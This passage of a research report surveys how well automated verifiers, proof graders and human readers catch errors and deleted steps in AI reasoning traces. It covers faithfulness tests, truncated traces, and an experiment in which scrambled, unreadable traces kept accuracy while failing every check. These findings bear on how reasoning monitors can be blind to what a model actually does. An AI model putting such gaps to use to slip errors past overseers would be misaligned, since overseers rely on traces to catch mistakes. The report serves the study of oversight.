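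A further experiment shows that a trace can help a model without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text. The model learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal lines. It answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces, but none of its traces passed the checks. Stable accuracy after a change to the traces is therefore weak evidence that they can still be checked.

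The program also missed some errors in complete traces because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. On the hardest problems, 109 traces passed all four checks but led to a wrong answer. In a similar case from the paper, the step used all the right quantities and the arithmetic was correct, but the model multiplied the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile and the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

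### Errors that no reading of the steps reveals

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes how some errors remain hidden even from a checker who examines every step perfectly. The paper's system, also called Theoria, rewrites a solution as a series of states, each of which lists what has been established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A perfect checker would, however, reject a step that relies on an unstated premise, because either the premise would appear as a change with no justification or the new state would be incomplete.

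But an error that never produces an unjustified change will pass. Saldivar and Slivinski give the example of a solution that misreads "at most" as "at least". If a question asks how many pizzas are possible with at most three toppings, a model can correctly count those with at least three instead. Their other example is a term whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps, each of which looks acceptable.

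A checker can sometimes catch a misreading by comparing the start of the trace with the question. Theoria uses a separate judge for this but acknowledges that subtle misreadings can get past it. The comparison is easier if the model has written down how it understood the problem, but terse traces like the Chain of Draft example tend to leave that out.

A trace can also fail by never addressing the point that decides the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that recommended walking to a car wash. Its reasoning was careful and consistent, but it never settled how the car would get there. No step was wrong, so a checker looking only for wrong steps would have flagged nothing.

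Saldivar and Slivinski separate two ways of missing an error. In an exposure failure, the text contains nothing that a correct checker would reject. In a judge failure, the text shows the error but the checker overlooks it. The chance of missing an error is then:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(checker misses it, given that it is exposed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full trace doesn't reveal 10% of errors and the checker overlooks 20% of those it does reveal. The checker then misses 10% + 90% × 20% = 28% of all errors. If a shorter trace doesn't reveal 40% of errors, the checker misses 40% + 60% × 20% = 52%. With the shorter trace, even a better checker that overlooks only 10% of the revealed errors would miss 46% of all errors.

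Theoria's results fit this account. Theoria compared its step-by-step judges with a single judge that read the whole proof, using 95 machine-generated proofs with one planted error each. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search.

| Planted error | Theoria | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise (32 proofs) | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Invented citation (20) | 100% | 90% |
| Arithmetic error (20) | 95% | 95% |
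| Misapplied theorem (14) | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Circular reasoning (9) | 100% | 100% |

Most of the advantage came from detecting hidden premises, as one would expect if writing premises out makes them easier to challenge. The rewriting did not help with arithmetic errors, which were already visible in the ordinary proofs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because Theoria also split the work among specialised judges. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Mukherjee and colleagues observed with the language models they tested.

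### What a cut-off trace leaves

If a trace is missing a step in the middle, the surrounding text may reveal the gap, but if the trace is cut off, the remaining steps may all be correct. The cut can also remove the evidence of an earlier mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a step may look plausible until its consequences appear later. For example, if a solution assumes that a quantity is positive and then derives a negative length, a careful reader will notice the contradiction and recheck the assumption. If the trace stops before the contradiction, the assumption still looks reasonable.

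Researchers have also cut traces on purpose, mostly to test faithfulness (whether the written reasoning influences the answer) rather than error detection. In an early test of this kind, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) stopped a model's trace after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and counted how often the answer matched the one it gave with the full trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. These traces averaged only four sentences.

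Later studies applied the same method to models that reason at much greater length. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the trace in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly found that steps shape the answer up to a certain point, after which they often have no effect on it.

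Datta and colleagues treat the later text as largely redundant and show that stopping early saves about 500 tokens per question with a 2% drop in accuracy. But a checker may still need that text. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) uses the category "Unfaithful but Correct Stop" for cases where the answer is right but the shortened trace does not logically support it. The paper found that early stopping did little harm to this kind of support overall. However, its analysis covered only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so it does not show how early stopping affects the detection of wrong answers.

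Cutting a trace short also makes the answer less reliable. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76.9% with no limit on reasoning. When the models had to answer once they reached a limit, it was 71.7% at 1,500 tokens, 65.5% at 500 and 53.4% with no reasoning. These averages include questions that the models finished within the limit. On the questions that the 1,500-token limit interrupted, accuracy was only about 56%, partly because harder questions tend to need longer traces. A checker who receives an answer with a cut-off trace therefore has less reasoning to read, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

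A cut-off trace sometimes contains no answer, which is easy to mistake for the absence of an error. *Committed Before Reasoning* first ran its experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model seemed to commit to wrong answers less often when it reasoned first, at rates of 45% to 95% depending on the condition. Reading the 35 traces that had reached no answer showed that the limit had cut off 31 of them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no traces were cut off, the rates rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit of reasoning first disappeared.

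A higher limit does not always solve the problem. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B model that left its reasoning unfinished on 55.1% of grade-school problems. It had reached the limit in only 0.4%. In almost all the other cases, the model stopped before reaching it.

A checker who must label every trace right or wrong has no good label for a trace with a missing step. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a monitor that reads part of a trace and predicts the model's answer, but can reply "N/A" if the text is not sufficient. This option also discourages the monitor from solving the question itself and presenting its own answer as one it found in the trace. A checker looking for errors could use a similar verdict.

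### When the checker can fill the gap

One objection is that competent readers routinely fill small gaps. They don't need a separate line to show that 60 + 8 = 68, and a proof that spelled out every such step would be tiring to read. Even Theoria, which requires explicit premises, has a filter that overrules its judges when their only objections to a step are pedantic.

The objection is right about small gaps. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted one intermediate value from the worked solutions to grade-school problems and had a small model finish them. The model reached the right answer 41.6% of the time when the missing value came early, 77.5% when it came in the middle and 97.9% when it came late. Madiraju also calls it "defensible" for a judge to pass a solution whose missing step can be inferred from the rest, if the judge is told only to decide whether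 the answer follows.

The harm from leaving out a step depends on the size of the gap relative to the checker's ability. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which studies missing steps in the solutions used to train models, notes that experts leave out whatever seems trivial to them, and that this can be a serious obstacle for readers without the same background. In its tests, a model with 72 billion parameters located about a third of the deleted steps, and one with 7 billion located about an eighth. In terms of the search model, a stronger checker has fewer moves to consider at each point, so it can bridge a longer gap before the search becomes too large.

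Leaving out a step can do less harm than stating it wrongly. When Madiraju replaced the intermediate value with a wrong one instead of deleting it, the same small model reached the right answer only 18.6% to 34.5% of the time, and it flagged the problem in only 34% of cases. A checker can catch a mistake that is written down, but a reader who trusts the text may carry it forward.

Even a more able checker can't establish that the model used the right method by filling in a missing step, because the checker supplies the correct step. In the manatee problem, a checker who fills in the missing line will write m = Q + w, get 16 and correctly conclude that the answer is 14. This confirms the answer, which may be all that the user needs. But a model that added A instead of Q will get the wrong answer if the user then relies on it for the version with one more salivary gland.

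## How automated checkers work through a solution

The program that checked the manatee problem had a list of the inputs each line should use. Few problems come with such a list, so developers mostly rely on language models as checkers. Some of these models score every step, some give the number of the first wrong step, and some write a report on the whole argument. All of them judge written text, but a missing step affects each kind differently.

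### Process reward models

A process reward model is a language model trained to score the steps of a solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes how software inserts a marker after every step, where the model gives the probability that the step is correct. A step counts as an error if its score is below a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold by trying many values and keeping the one with the best F1 score. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the first step below the threshold as the solution's first error.

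An unwritten step has no marker, so it gets no score. The effect on the solution's overall score depends on whether developers take the lowest step score, multiply the step scores together or average them. The scores below, for the faulty jacket working, are invented.

| | All four lines | Line 3 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |
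| Product | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Leaving out the wrong line raises the overall score under all three rules. The model may lower the last line's score to 0.50 because the $8 there has no source, and 0.50 would then be the new minimum. But it might do the same to a correct trace that adds an unexplained $6, so the low score would be evidence of a gap, not a mistake.

The product also favours short traces. Four steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.92, while forty such steps have a product of 0.45, even if every step is right. The mean can hide a low score in a long trace, since one step at 0.20 among 39 at 0.95 still gives an average of 0.93. The minimum avoids both problems but depends entirely on a single score. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a product in which each step scores 1 or 0, so a single rejected step fails the solution.

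A score can also take the model's uncertainty into account. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a model to estimate κ, a measure of how reliable its own probability μ is, and then lowers the score accordingly:

score = μ − 0.5σ, where σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

If μ is 0.80, a κ of 3 gives a σ of 0.20 and a score of 0.70, while a κ of 15 gives a σ of 0.10 and a score of 0.75. The checker therefore gives a written step a lower score when its estimate is less certain, but it can't adjust for an unwritten step, which has no μ.

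The scores depend on how the trace is split into steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) criticises the common practice of splitting at line breaks, because a model may give a valid step a low score merely for being cut off at an awkward point. Terse traces can cause the opposite problem, in which a checker scores several inferences as one step. Guo and colleagues, for example, join any step of fewer than 12 tokens to the next one so that each unit has enough content to judge, and many lines in the Chain of Draft style are shorter than that.

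Pandit and colleagues also object that process reward models measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. If so, the faulty line m = A + w in the manatee problem could score well even in a complete trace, because it leads to the right answer.

### Verifiers that name the first wrong step

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a solution before it gives a verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that typically writes a paragraph about each step. It then answers in the ProcessBench format, with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

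The verifier cannot report a missing step directly, because a missing step has no number. If it treats the gap as an error, it has to flag the step that comes after. If it fills the gap without flagging it, it returns −1. Either verdict could be correct, depending on the annotators' instructions.

Zhou and colleagues call a verifier under-critical if it passes a wrong solution and over-critical if it rejects a correct one. In one under-critical case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The right result is x + 59, but the verifier repeated the solution's working and accepted the wrong answer. In an over-critical case, the verifier rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the solution had not made clear which side was the length. A verifier can also find that a solution is wrong but name the wrong step.

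The verifier's written reasons may not decide its verdict. The researchers found that its tendency to accept or reject a step was already present in its internal activity at the paragraph break before it began discussing that step. By altering this activity in Qwen3-8B, they could make the verifier stricter or more lenient. At the best settings, making it stricter reduced under-critical mistakes by 33.3%, and making it more lenient reduced over-critical ones by 56.5%. Applying the same change to every solution reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so they developed VerifySteer, which first estimates whether a solution is likely to be correct and then adjusts the strictness accordingly.

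Lenient verifiers are a particular risk with terse traces, where one line may combine several inferences. To find an error in such a line, the verifier has to work out those inferences again, but it can accept the line just by repeating it.

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, is a harder benchmark than ProcessBench. It has 200 solutions to 80 competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three-quarters of the problems are open-ended, so their solutions can't be checked against a short answer. Specialists spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They gave no credit for "X follows from Y" if the solution had not justified Y, and they marked any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

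The table gives scores for locating the first error, using ProcessBench's version of F1.

| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 | Pandit and colleagues, October 2025 |
| GPT-5 | not given | 69.7 | Pandit and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.6 | 8.4 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 30.4 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |
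| FARE-20B, a model trained for checking, with VerifySteer | not given | 51.1 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |

Most of the low scores come from checkers being too lenient. Llama-3.3-70B passed 88.1% of the correct solutions in Hard2Verify but located the error in only 4.4% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 89.5 when it only had to detect that a solution contained an error, not locate it.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which a model first proposes possible errors and then, in separate calls, judges whether each one is real and serious. With a false alarm rate of at most 5%, OSVerify caught 85.7% of the wrong solutions in Hard2Verify using GPT-5-mini and 84.7% using gpt-oss-120b. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold for flagging a solution using the same solutions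 they tested. They also tested OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b on a separate collection of university competition problems, this time setting the threshold in advance, and it caught 77.6% of the wrong solutions with a 4% false alarm rate.

All these checkers are much weaker than the strongest current models. Nie and colleagues chose weak ones because the latest models might simply solve the benchmark problems. When they ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

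The benchmark labels also contain errors, which makes strong checkers look too strict. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that was labeled correct. In 9 cases GPT-5 had found a serious error that the annotators missed, in another 9 it had objected to something minor, and in the other 2 its objection was nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

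### Proof graders and justification gaps

A grader of mathematical proofs needs a way to classify a step that may be true but lacks an argument. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had their grader sort faults into two categories. The grader was part of a system that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

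| | Critical error | Justification gap |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | a false statement or a fallacy that breaks the argument | a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete |
| What the grader does | explains the error and skips every later step that relies on it | explains the gap and assumes that the conclusion is true |
| What it checks next | any parts of the proof that do not depend on the error | all the remaining steps |

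In the grader's instructions, one example of a critical error is claiming that A > B and C > D together imply A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this would mean that 2 > 3.) The instructions also forbid the grader to correct errors or fill gaps itself, which prevents it from supplying a good argument that is missing from the solution.

The procedure can record a mistake as a mere gap in justification. Suppose a proof goes straight from x² = 5x to x = 5, omitting the solution x = 0. A grader that marks this step as a gap then assumes that x = 5 is the only solution, and may find nothing wrong with the rest. Anyone who treats gaps as minor will then accept a false conclusion.

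Huang and Yang distinguish major gaps from minor ones, and reject a solution if a major gap remains after repeated attempts to repair it. They admit that a minor gap may be hard to define, since it "could sometimes be viewed as concise argument". Their grader sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps. They observed that it seldom missed a critical error, but did not measure the rate.

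*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference such instructions make. It tested the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a general checking prompt based on ProcessBench's and with a prompt from Huang and Yang's system.

| | General prompt | Huang and Yang's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs: share of correct proofs that pass | 99.9% | 87.1% |
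| Competition proofs: share of passed proofs that are correct | 18.3% | 57.6% |
| Problems with a numerical answer: share of right-answer solutions that pass | 74.9% | 15.5% |
| Problems with a numerical answer: share of passed solutions with the right answer | 58.2% | 64.9% |

On proofs, the stricter prompt was clearly better. On problems with a numerical answer, it rejected almost 85% of the solutions that had the right answer, and those it passed were only slightly more likely to be right. Half the solutions in that test had the right answer, so a checker that passed solutions at random would have scored about 50% on the last row. Some of the rejected solutions probably contained faulty reasoning, but solutions to numerical problems also tend to leave more steps unproved, and the results do not show how many were rejected for each reason.

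Training a grader can have a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve their model's judgements of proofs, but its precision on numerical answers hardly changed. They suspect it had mostly learned to recognise missing justifications and had not got better at judging the mathematics. A grader like that may reject a correct but terse proof and accept a wrong one that explains every line.

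OSVerify has a more precise rule about gaps. Its instructions tell the model to flag one only if both of these are true:

1. The step is load-bearing, meaning that the rest of the proof depends on it.
2. A competent reader could not fill in the missing justification by standard methods.

The step from 60 + 8 to 68 fails the second condition, so OSVerify should ignore it. The step from x² = 5x to x = 5 meets both conditions, because no standard method can prove it. Other examples in the instructions are an appeal to a symmetry that does not hold, an induction without its base case, and a theorem used without checking that its conditions apply.

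The rule tests whether someone could complete the argument, which is the right test for a proof. It therefore wouldn't require OSVerify to flag a missing line for m in the manatee problem, even if the model had added the wrong quantity.

The standard for a serious gap also varies with the setting. For Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues told OSVerify to reject a solution if it omitted any nontrivial argument the problem required. For a set of research-level problems, they accepted expert sketches. They treated an omission as minor if the solution stated the claim and gave a coherent route to it, even if the missing lemma was difficult.

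People miss large omissions too. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they relabelled five of the 42 solutions marked correct as incorrect. Four contained a false step, and the fifth left out half of the required proof, an upper bound that takes a full page in the official solution. Human reviewers had missed this omission in three rounds of review.

### Errors that become visible later

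A checker that reads forwards tests whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, published in September 2026, points out that the first step to fail this test may only carry over a mistake from an earlier one. It proposes a method called PRO that also looks ahead.

PRO divides the trace into blocks and checks each block twice. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the accepted earlier blocks support the block. The outgoing check tests whether the block gives a valid basis for the next one.

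| Incoming check | Outgoing check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fails | not needed | rejected |
| passes | passes | accepted |
| passes | fails | mismatch, which needs a closer look |

Suppose a class of 20 pupils has 50% more girls than boys, and the task is to find the number of boys, which is 8. A trace begins "50% of 20 is 10, so there are 10 girls" and continues "That leaves 10 boys." A superficial check might accept the first line, since its arithmetic is right and its numbers come from the question. But the second line gives equal numbers of girls and boys, which contradicts the question, so the outgoing check on the first line should fail.

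After a mismatch, PRO splits the two blocks into smaller units and checks them again, because one block often contains several operations. If the inconsistency remains, it lists the steps that might have caused it and compares them. This last stage is necessary because a contradiction does not always appear where the error began.

The paper proves that no rule based only on the results of incoming checks can always find where an inconsistency first becomes detectable. Two traces can give identical results on every incoming check and still differ in where that happens.

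The outgoing check needs the following block as an input, so PRO automatically passes the last block, which has none. If the trace about the class stops after "there are 10 girls", that line becomes the last block, and only the incoming check can catch the mistake. If the trace instead omits a step in the middle, PRO compares a block with one that may depend on something unstated, and a correct block can fail the outgoing check. Splitting the two blocks more finely may not help, since neither contains the missing inference.

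### Lines that merge several inferences

Each kind of checker can also meet a line that states the result of several inferences without showing them.

| Checker | What it does with the merged line | How an error can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | gives the whole line one score | the result looks plausible |
| Generative verifier | gives the line one verdict, and may redo the inferences in its own reasoning | the verifier repeats the line and accepts it |
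| Proof grader | decides whether the argument is complete enough, and may record a gap | the grader assumes the result is true, or considers the gap easy to fill |
| PRO | splits the line if it passes the incoming check but conflicts with the next block | the next block is missing, or is consistent with the error |

None of these verdicts identifies which of the merged inferences is wrong, unless the checker reconstructs them.

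Several studies have varied how much of a solution a checker examines at a time, without changing the solution. Huang and colleagues told a model to concentrate on a few lines of a proof at a time, and it caught more errors than when it read the whole proof once, as long as the pieces were small enough. Their best method checks the whole proof first and then halves the pieces, rejecting the proof if any check finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

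Some of that gain comes from being stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues also checked proofs step by step and failed any proof with a rejected step. The proofs that passed were more often correct, but so many correct proofs failed that overall accuracy fell. Nie and colleagues controlled for strictness by holding the false alarm rate below a fixed limit. Dividing solutions into smaller parts still raised the detection rate, mostly in the first two rounds of division. OSVerify checks each part with the full solution as context, because a step can look unjustified without the steps before it.

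These results concern errors that are somewhere in the text, not inferences that nobody wrote down.

No published experiment seems to have given the same checker solutions with known errors, each written at several levels of detail. Experiments that delete a step from a correct solution come close, but in those the missing step is itself the error the checker has to find.

The closest test is part of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system uses a language model to rewrite a proof as separate modules, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as showing that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. After the rewriting placed the earlier result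 beside the lemma, the checker detected that the lemma's claim was too strong.

On Hard2Verify, the full system found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, roughly the same as GPT-5.4 mini reading the original solutions, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When the researchers removed the separate checks and had the model grade the rewritten proof in a single pass, it still did better than when it graded the original. This suggests that stating premises explicitly helps a checker even when nothing else about the checking changes. The comparison is imperfect because the model that rewrites a proof may repair an error or introduce a new one.

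Similar evidence comes from formal checking, in which software translates a proof into a language that a computer can verify. *StepProof* (Hu, 2025) describes a system that does this sentence by sentence. The system verified proofs more often after people made small changes to the wording to suit step-by-step checking, but the experiment did not measure how often it caught errors.

Scores on the main benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well checkers handle heavily compressed traces. Pandit and colleagues removed solutions with only a few long, dense steps before building Hard2Verify, and the ProcessBench team had a model redraw paragraph breaks. Both choices make annotation more reliable, but they leave out or reshape some of the solutions that would be hardest for a checker to divide into steps.

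## Experiments that delete a step and ask who notices

One way to test whether checkers notice gaps is to delete a step from sound reasoning and ask them whether the result contains an error. Of the two studies that do this most directly, one tested 800 people and six models on explanations of moral judgments, and the other tested four models on grade-school arithmetic.

### People reading explanations of moral judgments

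Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used 400 scenarios from a benchmark of moral questions. Each consists of an image and a short description, which the benchmark labels acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote step-by-step explanations, half of them ending in the benchmark's verdict and half in the opposite one. Another model and two human annotators confirmed that each explanation was complete, consistent and true to the image. The researchers left some explanations clean and put one error into each of the others:

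- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it denied its original claim.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Each participant read one explanation and said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7.

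| Explanation | Flagged overall | Flagged when the verdict matched the benchmark | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People flagged omissions 24 percentage points more often than clean explanations. For contradictions and inventions the difference was more than 50 points.

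People also flagged clean explanations nearly seven times as often when the verdict contradicted the benchmark, probably because many of them disagreed with the verdict and took it as a sign of bad reasoning. Some of those flags may not be false alarms, since an explanation that reaches the wrong verdict arguably contains a bad inference somewhere. When the verdict matched the benchmark, false alarms almost disappeared, but people still missed 69% of the omissions. This case is the closest to a solution with the right answer but a missing step.

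Some participants may have noticed a gap and still answered no, because a missing premise isn't obviously a "factual or logical error". Park and colleagues also suggest that some readers found the missing sentence too obvious to need stating. More people may therefore have noticed the gap than the 39.4% who objected to it.

The study also measured how often people missed an error and still relied on the explanation, meaning they gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of omission cases, 14.5% of contradiction cases and 13.0% of invention cases. Most of the difference arises because people missed omissions more often. Among those who missed the error, about 45% relied heavily on an explanation with an omission, compared with 47% for a contradiction and 39% for an invention. However, the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same measure, 42% of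 omission cases with a matching verdict and 35% with an opposite one, which cannot average to 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both versions, but if the appendix is right, missing an omission also left people more willing to rely on the system than missing another kind of error did.

Confident wording made people less likely to object. The researchers added phrases such as "it is evident that" to some explanations and words such as "might" and "perhaps" to others. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include the clean explanations, because the three flawed kinds alone would average about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the effect was strongest for omissions. If a provider's summary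 drops a model's hedges as well as some of its steps, the more confident wording might make the missing steps harder to spot, but the study did not test summaries.

### The same explanations read by models

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can read images, including three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The six models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions.

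The researchers ran the task five times per explanation, with 50 explanations of each kind. The model caught contradictions in 100% of the runs, inventions in 95.6% and omissions in 28.4%. The missed omissions were concentrated in particular explanations. The model missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs and caught the other 42% in about two-thirds of runs. If it had an independent 28.4% chance of catching any given omission on each run, it would have caught about 81% of them at least once. Running the same model again therefore helps less than its average detection rate suggests.

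The instructions given to the model made a much bigger difference. The researchers compared three prompts:

| What the prompt told the judge to do | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught | False alarms on clean explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Use definitions of the three error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
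| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations have an omission and the other 900 are clean. When asked the general question, the judge finds 31 of the omissions and raises 180 false alarms. When given definitions, it finds 79 and still raises 180 false alarms. When told to look for missing premises, it finds 90 but raises 450 false alarms. This last change adds 11 detected omissions and 270 false alarms, and the judge also becomes worse at catching the other two kinds of error.

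The test's design probably makes the middle prompt look better than it is. The researchers kept an edited explanation only if a judge model using the same error types confirmed the intended error, so omissions that such a judge couldn't see were less likely to be included. An operator also has to know which kinds of error to define. Park and colleagues point out that this makes targeted prompts least useful for errors nobody has anticipated.

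The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the 30% to 68% range for the six models. One passage says the main analysis used the prompt with definitions, while the appendix and the list of limitations say the models got the general question. If they got the general question, better instructions would probably have raised the range considerably.

### How common omissions are in ordinary explanations

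Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common naturally occurring error and the hardest to detect. They collected explanations from the six models for 200 scenarios, had GPT-5.2 label the errors, and report that omissions account for roughly 56% to 68% of the "profiled chains".

The 56% to 68% is more plausibly a share of the errors than of all the explanations. It cannot be a share of all the explanations if the other figures are right, because in a separate check on GPT-5.2's own explanations, the judge found an error of any kind in only 19% to 26%, depending on the prompt. If 23% of explanations contain an error and 60% of those errors are omissions, about 14% of explanations contain an omission.

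Even that estimate may be too high. In the prompt comparison, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of clean explanations, which is close to the total error rate it found in ordinary explanations. However, two people reviewed a sample of the labels, with 92% agreement. Omissions may well be the most common error in these explanations, but the study does not establish how common they are.

Evidence from mathematics also suggests that models often skip steps. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared reference solutions to competition problems with model solutions that reached the correct answer. On average, the model solutions lacked 46% of the reference steps when the models worked without tools and 49% when they could run code. These figures overstate the gaps, because a model that takes a different valid route also lacks the reference steps. But the researchers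 also read a set of solutions that their metrics had marked as high-risk, and in about 55% of these the model had used code results in place of an argument, for example by testing many cases instead of proving the general claim.

### Four judges and a missing line of arithmetic

Madiraju tested omissions in a setting closer to the mistakes this report mainly covers. Four open-weight models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, read worked solutions to grade-school math problems and judged whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required computational step, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

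| Judge | Flagged when intact | Flagged with a step deleted | Flagged with a fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. As mentioned earlier, Madiraju considers such a pass defensible if the missing step can be inferred. Take the correct working for the jacket and delete the line that subtracts the discount:

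1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The tax is 10% of $60, which is $6.
3. The customer pays $60 + $6 = $66.

The $60 now appears without explanation, but any reader can see that it is $80 − $20. The answer is right and follows from the problem, so a judge has good reason to pass it. The high pass rates show that the judges were insensitive to missing steps, which is different from accepting bad reasoning.

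The results for the smaller judges are weak evidence either way. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" for 148 of 150 items, so it may have been approving them regardless of content. Madiraju did not include solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether these judges could catch any mistakes.

Gemma-4-26B's results are more informative. It flagged invented facts far more often than it flagged intact solutions, so it could detect some flaws, but it flagged few of the deleted steps. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would pass invented support more often than gaps. All four models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the pass rates are not reliable estimates for a frontier model.

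### Deletions in mathematics, code and medicine

A judge that passes a solution may still recognise that it is incomplete. Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this in *C2-Faith* by asking models to rate completeness from 0 to 4. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step and deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps. At the highest rate, a typical 13-step solution loses six of its eight middle steps. For comparison, GPT-4.1 rated the shortened solutions after seeing the originals and the deleted steps.

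| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 with the deleted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

The judges lowered their ratings as more steps disappeared, but not by enough. With 70% of the middle gone, they still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4. The comparison ratings come from a model, so they are not a firm standard, but GPT-4.1 clearly gave higher ratings when it wasn't shown the missing steps.

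The same models were much better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one. Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a plausible but illogical version and asked the models whether it followed from the earlier steps. The models rejected it 83% to 95% of the time, but they also rejected 10% to 30% of the original steps. When they had to find the bad step in a whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and in 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. Their leniency about missing steps is more surprising because they were evidently not lenient in general, given how many sound solutions they marked as wrong.

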